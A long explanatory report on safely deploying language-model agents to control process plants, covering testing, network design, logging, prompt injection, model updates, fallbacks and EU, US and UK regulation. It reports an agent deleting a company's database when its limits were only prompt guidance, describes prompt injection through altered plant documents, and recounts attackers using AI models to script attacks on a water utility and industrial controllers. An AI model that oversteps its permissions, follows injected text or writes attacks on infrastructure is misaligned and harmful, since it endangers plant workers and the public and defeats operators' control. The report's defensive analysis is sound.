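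A simulation can leave out much of what makes a real plant difficult to control. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses language models to choose the tuning constants of control loops. The models succeeded in 75–89% of cases on 100 simple simulated processes and in 77–79% on 100 slightly more complex ones. According to the paper, these results do not establish readiness for a plant, because actuator limits, measurement noise, errors in the process model and response time still need testing. Engineers can add all of these to a simulation. They should also keep the simulated process running while the agent works, so that the test includes the effects of any delay.

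In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controllers and operator screens run a simulated reactor. This exposes mistakes in the connections, such as a feed setpoint that the agent sends in cubic metres per hour and the controller reads as a percentage of full flow. It is also the right time to cause failures deliberately, for example by unplugging the network or stopping the agent between two steps of a recovery. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends starting with crude tests, because engineers can repeat them quickly, and using more realistic equipment later.

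The agent then runs alongside the plant, receiving live data and writing proposals that nobody carries out. At first, operators should not see the proposals, so that engineers can compare them with what the operators decided on their own, free of automation bias. Later, operators can see the proposals and enter the ones they accept, as at ENEOS.

Serious disturbances are rare, so a six-month trial tests the agent on few of them. If five a month need action, the agent faces 30. An agent that handled all 30 correctly could still fail in up to 10% of such cases, by the rule of three. A trial from October to March would also miss the summer, when the reactor's cooling water is warmest and the margin smallest.

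The ENEOS program took about five years to get from an algorithm to formal adoption, even though it controlled only two valves. Yokogawa (2022) dates the algorithm to 2018, an experiment on a training system to 2019 and one on a simulator of an entire plant to April 2020. The program had controlled the column for almost a year when ENEOS adopted it in March 2023, according to Yokogawa. Later projects should be faster, since the algorithm was new then.

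Once the agent has authority over one unit, engineers will find differences between the real unit and the simulation. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) makes finding them part of commissioning. Its machine moves a continuous sheet of material between rolls. After the controller goes live, a language-model agent compares real performance with simulated performance, looks for the cause of any gap and proposes new controller settings. Each proposal must pass a simulation before it reaches the machine, and the cycle repeats until performance meets fixed limits, including one set at 5% of the target tension. This check is weak because a gap shows that the simulation is wrong somewhere, yet the new settings are still tested in simulation. At a hazardous plant, engineers should correct the simulation before they use it to approve anything.

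A plant also needs conditions for moving back a stage. CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. At the reactor, one threshold might be three forecasts in a day that each miss the measured temperature by more than 2 °C.

### Connecting the agent to the plant network

An agent that runs in a distant data centre can get readings from the plant without having access to the plant network. A computer on the plant side can copy selected readings to a buffer zone between the plant and office networks, where the agent can collect them. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends that every connection start from inside the plant network. Outsiders who need access, such as a supplier's support staff, should go through a monitored gateway that is open only while they are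 using it.

This raises a problem for an agent with authority, because its commands have to reach the plant. One solution is for the agent to leave its proposal in the buffer zone. A small program on the plant side opens an outward connection every minute, collects the proposal, tests it against the permitted ranges and writes the setpoint itself. The plant then accepts no inbound connection that an attacker on the office network could use. The plant-side program still has to check each proposal, because a harmful setpoint does the same damage whether the plant collects it or somebody sends it.

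Hardware that physically allows data to flow only outward gives stronger protection. It also rules out automatic commands, so an operator has to type in each change. This is probably the best arrangement for an agent that only advises.

The agent also needs its own account. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains that an agent working inside an employee's login session has the same access as the employee. An agent on a control engineer's laptop might therefore be able to change a trip limit, and the record would show that the engineer did it. With a separate account, engineers can give the agent access to only the feed setpoint and can cut it off without locking out a person. CISA wants the logs to distinguish the agent from both human users and ordinary machines.

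Vyas and colleagues consider a complete record of each decision non-negotiable for industrial use. It should contain the proposed action, the information the agent retrieved, the result of the check, the outcome and the exact model version. These records are small enough to keep in full. If the agent makes a decision every 15 minutes and each record takes 50 kilobytes, a year of records fills less than 2 gigabytes. The agent's user account should be able to add records but not edit them.

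### When the input is false or manipulated

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who can alter a document the agent reads may be able to change what the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Vyas and colleagues consider it a credible threat as soon as a model reads plant documents. False sensor data can also mislead the agent, as it can a person or a conventional controller.

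An outdated instruction can mislead an agent even without an attacker. For example, if someone writes a maintenance note to ignore high readings from a temperature sensor during a calibration, and nobody removes it afterwards, the agent may treat a real temperature rise a month later as part of a calibration.

Filters and warnings in the prompt can reduce the number of such mistakes, but permissions limit the damage from those that remain. If the agent's account can set the feed only between 2.0 and 4.2 m³/h, no document can make the agent set a feed outside that range, and engineers can calculate the worst outcome within it in advance. It also helps if the component that reads free text cannot write to the controls and can pass only a diagnosis from a fixed list to the component that does.

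Security Magazine describes a case outside industrial control in which an agent deleted a company's database. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace says the agent's limits seem to have been in the prompt, as "guidance rather than constraint". If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the attempt would have failed harmlessly.

### What changes after start-up

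Limits that were safe on the first day can become unsafe without any change to the agent. Suppose each cubic metre per hour of feed gives off 25 kW in the reactor, and the jacket can remove at most 110 kW. The top of the agent's range, 4.2 m³/h, gives off 105 kW, which is safe. Then the plant buys feed from a new supplier that is 10% more concentrated. At the same flow it gives off

$$4.2 \times 27.5 = 115.5\ \text{kW}$$

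and the reactor heats up. The top of the range has to come down to 4.0 m³/h. Deposits in the jacket have the same effect from the other side, since they lower the 110 kW.

If a procedure is revised so that operators close the drain valve before they switch pumps, but the agent's database still has the old order, the agent and the operators will work against each other during a fault. The list of places to update after every revision should include the agent's copy of the procedure.

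Vyas and colleagues note that suppliers may alter cloud models without notice, even when the models have version numbers. Engineers can reduce this risk by pinning the version, which means always requesting one exact version instead of the latest. Pinning works only until the supplier withdraws that version, so the contract should specify a notice period for withdrawal. A model on the plant's own computers changes only when staff change it. It will usually be less capable, but may be good enough for a narrow task. The small model in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* has 0.6 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor and did well at its one task after further training.

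After every update, engineers should replay a fixed set of fault cases. Vyas and colleagues recommend accepting the new version only if its actions pass the check, whether or not its text resembles the old version's. Two versions can produce almost identical text but propose opposite actions, such as "lower the feed to 3.2" and "raise the feed to 3.2". Vyas and colleagues also expect an update to break the output format more often than the reasoning. For example, the new version might write "3.2 m³/h" where the plant-side program accepts only "3.2", so the program would reject every proposal.

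One replay of each case is not enough, because the answers vary. If the new version fails a case 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ replays is

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

which is 10% for one replay and 95% for 29. With 50 cases, that makes 1,450 runs, or about $3,400 at the price of Alhazmi's main model. The set should include quiet periods, since a new version may intervene more often than the old one. Engineers should also add every new incident to it and keep some cases away from whoever writes the prompts, so that nobody tunes the agent to the test.

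### Management of change

Hazardous plants already use a formal review, called management of change, to decide whether a modification is safe before making it. The review records what will change and why, how the change affects safety, which procedures and training need updating, and who has approved it. Plants usually exempt a replacement in kind, such as swapping a worn pump for an identical one.

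A new version of a model needs a review, even if it has the same name and better benchmark scores. So does an edit to the prompt, even if it seems as minor as correcting a document. Neither is a replacement in kind. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed how Rosenthal's agent chose its targets on the distillation column. New tools, wider setpoint ranges and faster decisions also need a review.

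When the plant's feed, catalyst or pumps change, the reviewers should also ask whether the agent's limits, database and fault cases still apply. If the existing form had included a line for this, the reviewers would have caught the concentrated feed.

CISA suggests also sending an advisory AI's recommendations through the plant's change process. This makes sense for a proposal to move an alarm limit. It is impossible for feed adjustments recommended every few minutes, so the reviewers should instead approve a range for those adjustments once.

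Some updates cannot wait, for instance when the supplier withdraws a faulty version overnight. The simplest rule is to remove the agent's write permission whenever its version changes and restore it after the replay and the review. The plant can then accept an urgent update immediately, because an agent that can only advise is less able to cause an upset.

### When the agent goes silent

Every plant with an agent needs a fallback for the moment when it stops working. There are four main choices:

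- **Hold the last setpoint.** This causes no disturbance and suits a steady plant. But the last setpoint may be halfway through a recovery, or already wrong, as on the distillation column where the check kept restoring a target that had drifted.
- **Return to the standard setpoint.** This suits an agent that only fine-tunes a healthy plant. If the agent had moved the setpoint because of a fault, it undoes the recovery.
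- **Move to a low-rate safe state.** Less feed means less heat, so the plant can tolerate more faults. It loses production, and not every process is stable at a low rate.
- **Shut down.** This is right when no operating state is safe. Shutting down and restarting bring their own hazards, and some materials solidify in the pipes.

The reactor shows how much the choice matters. Deposits have reduced the jacket's maximum cooling to 85 kW. The normal feed of 4.0 m³/h gives off 100 kW, and it takes 3,000 kJ to warm the contents by 1 °C. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the feed reacts as soon as it arrives and that the maximum cooling stays the same. The time to the trip at 175 °C is then

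$$t = \frac{3000 \times (175 - T)}{Q_{\text{reaction}} - Q_{\text{cooling}}}\ \text{seconds}$$

with both heat flows $Q$ in kilowatts.

At 10:00 the coolant valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise from 165 °C at 0.3 °C a minute. At 10:10 it reaches 168 °C, and the agent lowers the feed to 3.6 m³/h. This slows the rise to 0.1 °C a minute. The agent plans to lower the feed further, to 3.2 m³/h, at 10:25, which would start to cool the reactor. At 10:12 the agent stops communicating.

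An agent that decides every 15 minutes normally sends nothing between decisions, so without further precautions nobody would notice its loss until at least 10:25. The agent should send a signal every minute to show that it is working. If the plant-side program declares it lost after three missed signals, the fallback starts at 10:15, when the temperature is 168.5 °C.

| Fallback at 10:15 | Feed, m³/h | Temperature per minute | What follows |
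|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setpoint | 3.6 | +0.1 °C | Alarm at 170 °C at 10:30, trip at 11:20 |
| Return to the standard setpoint | 4.0 | +0.3 °C | Alarm at 10:20, trip at about 10:37 |
| Low-rate safe state | 2.0 | −0.7 °C | Back to 165 °C at 10:20, still producing |
| Shut down | 0 | −1.7 °C | Back to 165 °C at about 10:17, production stops |

Holding the setpoint leaves the operator 50 minutes between the alarm and the trip, which may be enough. The standard setpoint is the worst of the four, although it sounds cautious. The low rate is the best here, provided the reactor still has most of its cooling. If the coolant pump also failed at 10:15 and left only 40 kW of cooling, the temperature would keep rising at the low rate, by 0.2 °C a minute. The fallback therefore needs a second step, such as shutting down if the temperature has not begun to fall after five minutes, when it would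 be 169.5 °C, still well below the trip. In a real reactor, unreacted feed built up in the vessel keeps giving off heat after the feed stops, so engineers should test these times in a more detailed simulation.

Going to the low rate at every interruption would be expensive. If the connection fails for more than three minutes twice a week, that makes about 100 production cuts a year, and someone would soon disable the fallback. It would be better to let the program hold the last setpoint for up to two hours if the temperature is at its setpoint, the coolant valve is less than 80% open and no recovery is under way. Otherwise it would go to the low rate.

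The ordinary control system has to carry out the fallback without the agent or its network connection. NCSC also asks plant owners whether people could run the process by hand if the connection is lost, and whether they have tested the procedure. When the agent comes back online, it should not resume control by itself. At 10:40 it might get readings of a cool reactor at half its normal feed, treat them as a fault and raise the feed to 4.0 again. An operator should restore its permission after checking that it has fresh readings and has been given the reason for the low feed.

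### Taking the agent out of service

Removing an agent permanently involves switching it off and dealing with anything that may have come to depend on it. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. At the reactor, this could include a production plan that assumes the agent's higher feed rate, or a maintenance schedule based on its estimate of the deposits.

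Removing the agent should go through management of change like any other modification. Engineers choose the setpoints the plant will run at afterwards and check the conventional loops in case someone tuned them to suit the agent. Operators practise on a simulator. Engineers should delete the agent's account and close its data connection only after these steps are complete. They should keep the logs, since an upset months later may have begun with one of the agent's decisions.

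A plant can test whether it is ready to operate without the agent by running one shift a month without it. If that shift worries the operators, they depend on the agent more than the plant probably assumed in its risk assessment.

### The incident record

There appears to be no public report of a process plant accident caused by an AI agent that the plant itself had put in control. The recorded cases involve attacks or security tests directed by people.

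Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders used Claude and GPT models in an attack on the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. They got into its office systems and tried to breach the control systems, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, is based on more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

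In August 2026, US agencies warned of attacks on Siemens controllers using AI-generated scripts. The extent of any damage is unclear. The OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes equipment damage as a risk in its summary, but classifies the event as one in which harm or disruption has already occurred.

Researchers at the security company Forescout accidentally destroyed industrial hardware in a laboratory while using Claude to adapt an attack from one model of controller to another. The OECD lists this as a hazard, not an incident, in *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), and notes that the work still needed significant human guidance. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models also moved physical equipment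 in an isolated test by the consultancy Booz Allen.

Attacks on industrial organisations still rarely reach machinery, with or without AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly 40 such attacks in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached machinery. These cases are a reason to secure the agent's connection, but they do not show how often a plant's own agent makes mistakes.

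There are few records of such mistakes, partly because few agents have been in a position to make them. The fault-diagnosis tools that Alhazmi reviews only give advice and have no authority over setpoints or control loops. Companies also have little reason to publish a mistake that hurt nobody, and an unnecessary production cut would hardly count as an incident. If an operator approved the setpoint, or the agent used an operator's login, investigators may attribute the upset to human error. Accident and near-miss reports should therefore state whether software proposed the action and, if so, which version.

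So the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, especially as nobody seems to have counted the agents in control.

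## Meeting laws, standards and official guidance

Few laws deal specifically with AI agents in process plants. Long-standing safety law covers any change that could cause a major accident, whether or not it involves AI. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some systems, but most of these duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Official guidance on AI in industrial control is more specific than either, but it is voluntary.

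### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a plant should use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

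Understanding AI includes knowing how it can fail in a plant. The agencies warn of false alarms that distract operators, models that become less accurate as the process changes, and staff who lose their manual skills. They want operators to learn to check the AI against another source, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. At the cooled reactor, an operator who doubts the agent's cooling report could have someone read the gauge on the coolant pipe.

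The guidance advises owners to ask whether an established tool would do the job before they choose AI. It gives the example of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example is a useful template, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, and a failure that the AI did not predict would usually be worse.

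The agencies also advise owners to demand a contract that describes every AI feature in the product, states where the models run and lets the operator switch AI features off. The supplier should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice.

The agencies recommend agreeing on who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, and auditing the system regularly. They state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They also advise owners to cover AI failures in their safety and incident procedures, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system.

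One of the two most important pieces of advice for an agent with authority over a plant is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance does not define a safety decision. Tripping the reactor is clearly one, and raising the feed when the jacket is fouled arguably is too, because a wrong choice can make a trip necessary.

The agencies also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They do not call for a ban, or say how much of this control is too much. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as points where a person steps in. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop in critical decisions. An agent that adjusts the feed within a narrow range and needs approval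 to change operating mode could probably follow this advice, but one that changes modes by itself while an operator watches probably could not.

The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. Of the companies credited as contributors, only BP runs process plants, and the others sell networking or security products.

The agencies do not appear to have issued a second edition, but they have published related guidance. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Germany and the Netherlands did not take part. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. It covers risks such as an agent gaining too much access, and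 NSA (2026) says it applies to critical infrastructure. Because the new guidance is about agents in general, the 2025 guidance remains more useful for deciding who may change a setpoint.

### Two ways to become high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. An industrial agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component in certain kinds of infrastructure. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product before sale.

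These duties were to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI system | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|
| Safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
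| Safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| System already in service before its start date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System already in service and intended for a public authority | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

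The exemption for systems already in service gives companies a reason to install an agent before the deadline. An agent built on a language model may not keep the exemption for long, because suppliers often replace their models. The amendment does not specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change to the design, which would end the exemption.

A part is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure could endanger them. The amendment clarified that systems intended only for optimisation, automation or convenience do not have a safety purpose, but it kept the failure criterion.

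An optimiser can be a safety component under the second test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide, even though saving energy is not a safety purpose. The draft is not binding, and the Commission published it in May 2026, before the amendment.

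### Which plants fall outside

Chemical plants, refineries and paper mills are not on the infrastructure list, however dangerous they are. An AI agent at one of these sites can be high-risk only through product law, unless the site also supplies something on the list, such as heat for a nearby town.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines cover only operators that their government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. A waterworks without that designation may therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, even if it runs the same agent with the same authority as a designated waterworks.

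The draft also defines safety components more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. The AI has to protect the infrastructure directly, so systems that only optimise performance do not count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. It excludes AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

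This test could miss the agents that need the most attention. It covers an AI sensor that warns of high pressure, but it may not cover an agent that raises pump pressure to save energy. That agent is an optimiser, so it may be excluded even if a wrong setpoint could burst a main.

The Commission's examples for electricity are also hard to apply. AI that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the AI only adds information to the decision. Many real systems would fit both descriptions.

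### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible. Its text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, lists what the people assigned to the task must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
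- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action, so an agent may adjust the feed by itself while an operator supervises. But the safe-state requirement is demanding. It would be hard to defend a stop button that left the feed of a badly fouled reactor at its last setpoint while the temperature kept rising.

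The company that uses the system has its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that it must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A plant would probably fail the authority requirement if its operators had to phone a manager before stopping the agent. The experiments with operators and clinicians cast doubt on whether people can exercise such oversight in practice.

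### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers pumps, compressors, mixers and centrifuges, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve by itself. A language model that stays fixed after training may not meet that description, but an agent that keeps learning from the plant might.

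The law firm Cooley explains that AI safety components in machinery could have been subject to both this regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The 2026 amendment removes most of the overlap by leaving machinery to its own regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers know which topics the requirements will cover, such as risk management and human oversight, but not how they will be worded.

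### Process-safety law already applies

The main process-safety laws all require companies to control changes to hazardous processes, though none was written with AI agents in mind. In the United States, the process safety management rule has applied since 1992 to plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. It requires these plants to follow management-of-change procedures whenever they alter their chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. Adding an agent that chooses setpoints changes at least the technology and the operating procedures.

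The company also has to train affected staff before start-up and review its hazard analysis at least every five years. Waiting for the next review to assess an agent would be a mistake, since the agent can cause upsets from its first day.

The rule depends on lists of chemicals and quantities, so a runaway reaction between unlisted chemicals may fall outside it. In 2002, the US Chemical Safety Board asked the government to close this gap. Employers still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

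How the EU's Seveso III directive applies to a site also depends on the quantities of dangerous substances there. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove at any time that they have. Operators of sites with the largest quantities must also write a safety report. If a modification could have significant consequences for major accidents, the operator must review that report, update it where necessary, and inform the authorities before making the change.

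An agent's authority determines whether it counts as such a modification. A read-only adviser usually would not count, unless operators come to depend on it. The illustrative agent in the reactor's risk calculation clearly would, because it made an accident a hundred times more likely.

Britain kept the Seveso rules after leaving the EU, in the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. Its general safety law also requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces both, says it expects a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety, and that the assessment should include the cyber threats they bring. This flexible approach can cover an agent without a new law, but each company has to work out how much testing is enough.

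### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have considered AI in more detail than most. In 2024, the US, British and Canadian regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They consider existing safety principles a good starting point but insufficient for the particular ways AI can fail. They propose judging each use by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. An agent that moves control rods would rank far higher on both measures than an assistant that searches maintenance records.

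They also recommend designing the rest of the plant to tolerate a failure of the AI, for example by keeping conventional systems separate from it. This is the same approach as keeping the reactor's trip independent of the agent.

The US regulator's 2023 AI strategy had already set out a scale of autonomy. At level 1 the AI offers insights, at level 2 it makes recommendations that people vet, at level 3 it makes decisions under human oversight, and at level 4 it is fully autonomous. An agent that changes setpoints within fixed limits would be at level 3. The scale is meant to help regulators plan their work, and listing a level does not mean it is approved for use in a reactor. The 2024 paper is not binding either, so a nuclear operator still has to make the full safety case for its own system.

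### One agent at a European chemical plant

Suppose the cooled reactor is at an EU chemical plant that holds enough dangerous material to need a Seveso safety report. The company buys an agent to raise production. The agent runs on top of the existing control system and may set the feed rate anywhere between 2.0 and 4.2 m³/h without human approval.

| Law | What it requires for this agent | When |
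|---|---|---|
| Seveso directive | Prevent major accidents, control the change, and review the safety report if the change is significant | Now |
| Worker-protection law | Assess the risks, train operators, and consult staff about the new technology | Now |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Manage cyber risks and report significant incidents, if the company is large enough | Now, through national law |
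| AI Act, on AI literacy | Help staff who use the agent to understand it | Now |
| AI Act, on infrastructure | High-risk duties, only if the site is a critical entity and the agent protects a listed supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, on products | High-risk duties, only if the agent is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Under the 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. Safety law places a stricter duty on this plant to train its operators.

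This agent is probably not high-risk. It fails the first test of a safety component because its purpose is to raise production. It may pass the second, since a wrong feed setpoint could endanger people. But to be high-risk it must also be part of a regulated product, and EU pressure-equipment law does not treat a plant that its owner assembles on site as one product. An agent sold as part of a packaged reactor unit could be classified differently. The European Commission says in its draft that software supplied as an add-on or a remote service can also be high-risk.

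The draft guidelines determine a system's purpose from its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the supplier advertises the agent as a way to predict and stop runaway reactions, the agent begins to resemble the draft's example of a safety component in pressure equipment: an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. The company should agree on the agent's purpose with the supplier in writing before it signs the contract.

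A Seveso inspector does not need the AI Act to ask hard questions. The following records would answer most of them:

| Record | What the inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Change reviews for the agent, each model version and each edit to the prompt | Whether the review came before the change, and who approved it |
| Hazard study and risk calculation | Whether the agent appears as a cause of upsets, and what credit the operator still receives |
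| List of the agent's permissions, with a network drawing | Whether it can write only to the feed setpoint and has no route to the trip |
| Test results | Whether they include conventional control, quiet periods and deliberate breakdowns |
| Operating procedures and training records | Whether every shift can stop the agent and run the reactor by hand |
| Log of the agent's decisions | What it did before each recent upset |
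| Written reasons for the AI Act classification, with the supplier's sales material | Whether the agent's stated purpose matches its actual use |

The law does not prescribe this exact set of records, but a company that cannot produce them would struggle to prove that it had taken all necessary measures. An inspector can learn most by comparing them. For example, they could pick one feed change from the log, find out which model version made it, and ask for that version's change review and test results. If the review is dated a week after the feed change, the plant did not follow its review procedure for that version.

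If the agent were high-risk, the Act would require more documentation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier would be responsible for much of this, but a company that develops its own agent has the duties of both supplier and user.

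### Gaps in the rules

The most practical gap is the lack of AI standards written for operational technology. CISA and its partners say that international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. They point owners to three European documents on AI, all about security. A secure agent can still choose a feed rate too high for a fouled cooling jacket to handle, and none of the three documents is designed to test for this. The agencies also say that AI may not meet the safety certification plants require, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for plants. The joint work on AI and functional safety may eventually fill part of the gap.

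Industry in Europe has mainly asked for more time. More than 110 EU-based companies joined calls for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The amendment delayed the rules by 16 months for infrastructure and 12 months for products. The companies' request was reasonable, since the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems are high-risk. But the delay does not make agents safer, and some companies may treat it as permission to wait. National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation.

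The Commission wants to close the gaps with guidance and standards that fit existing product law. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act's risk management with the procedures companies already have. The guidelines would help a supplier of pressure equipment avoid doing the same work twice, but they would do little for the chemical plant above, because its agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

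Europe may also lack people qualified to assess such agents. The 2026 amendment lists, by code, the types of AI for which an assessment body can seek approval. One code covers generative AI, and another covers "emerging" technologies, including agentic AI, that the other codes do not. A plant agent built on a language model could fit either code, so its supplier may struggle to find the right assessor.

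These laws also don't ensure that the industry learns from an agent's mistakes. EU countries have to report major accidents to the Commission, such as those that kill someone or release a large quantity of a dangerous substance. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems. If the agent at the chemical plant pushes the reactor to 175 °C and the trip works, the company may not have to tell anyone outside the site. National inspectors could begin to fill this gap without a new law by asking, on their next routine visit to each Seveso site, whether an agent can write to the site's controls and which trips the agent has caused.
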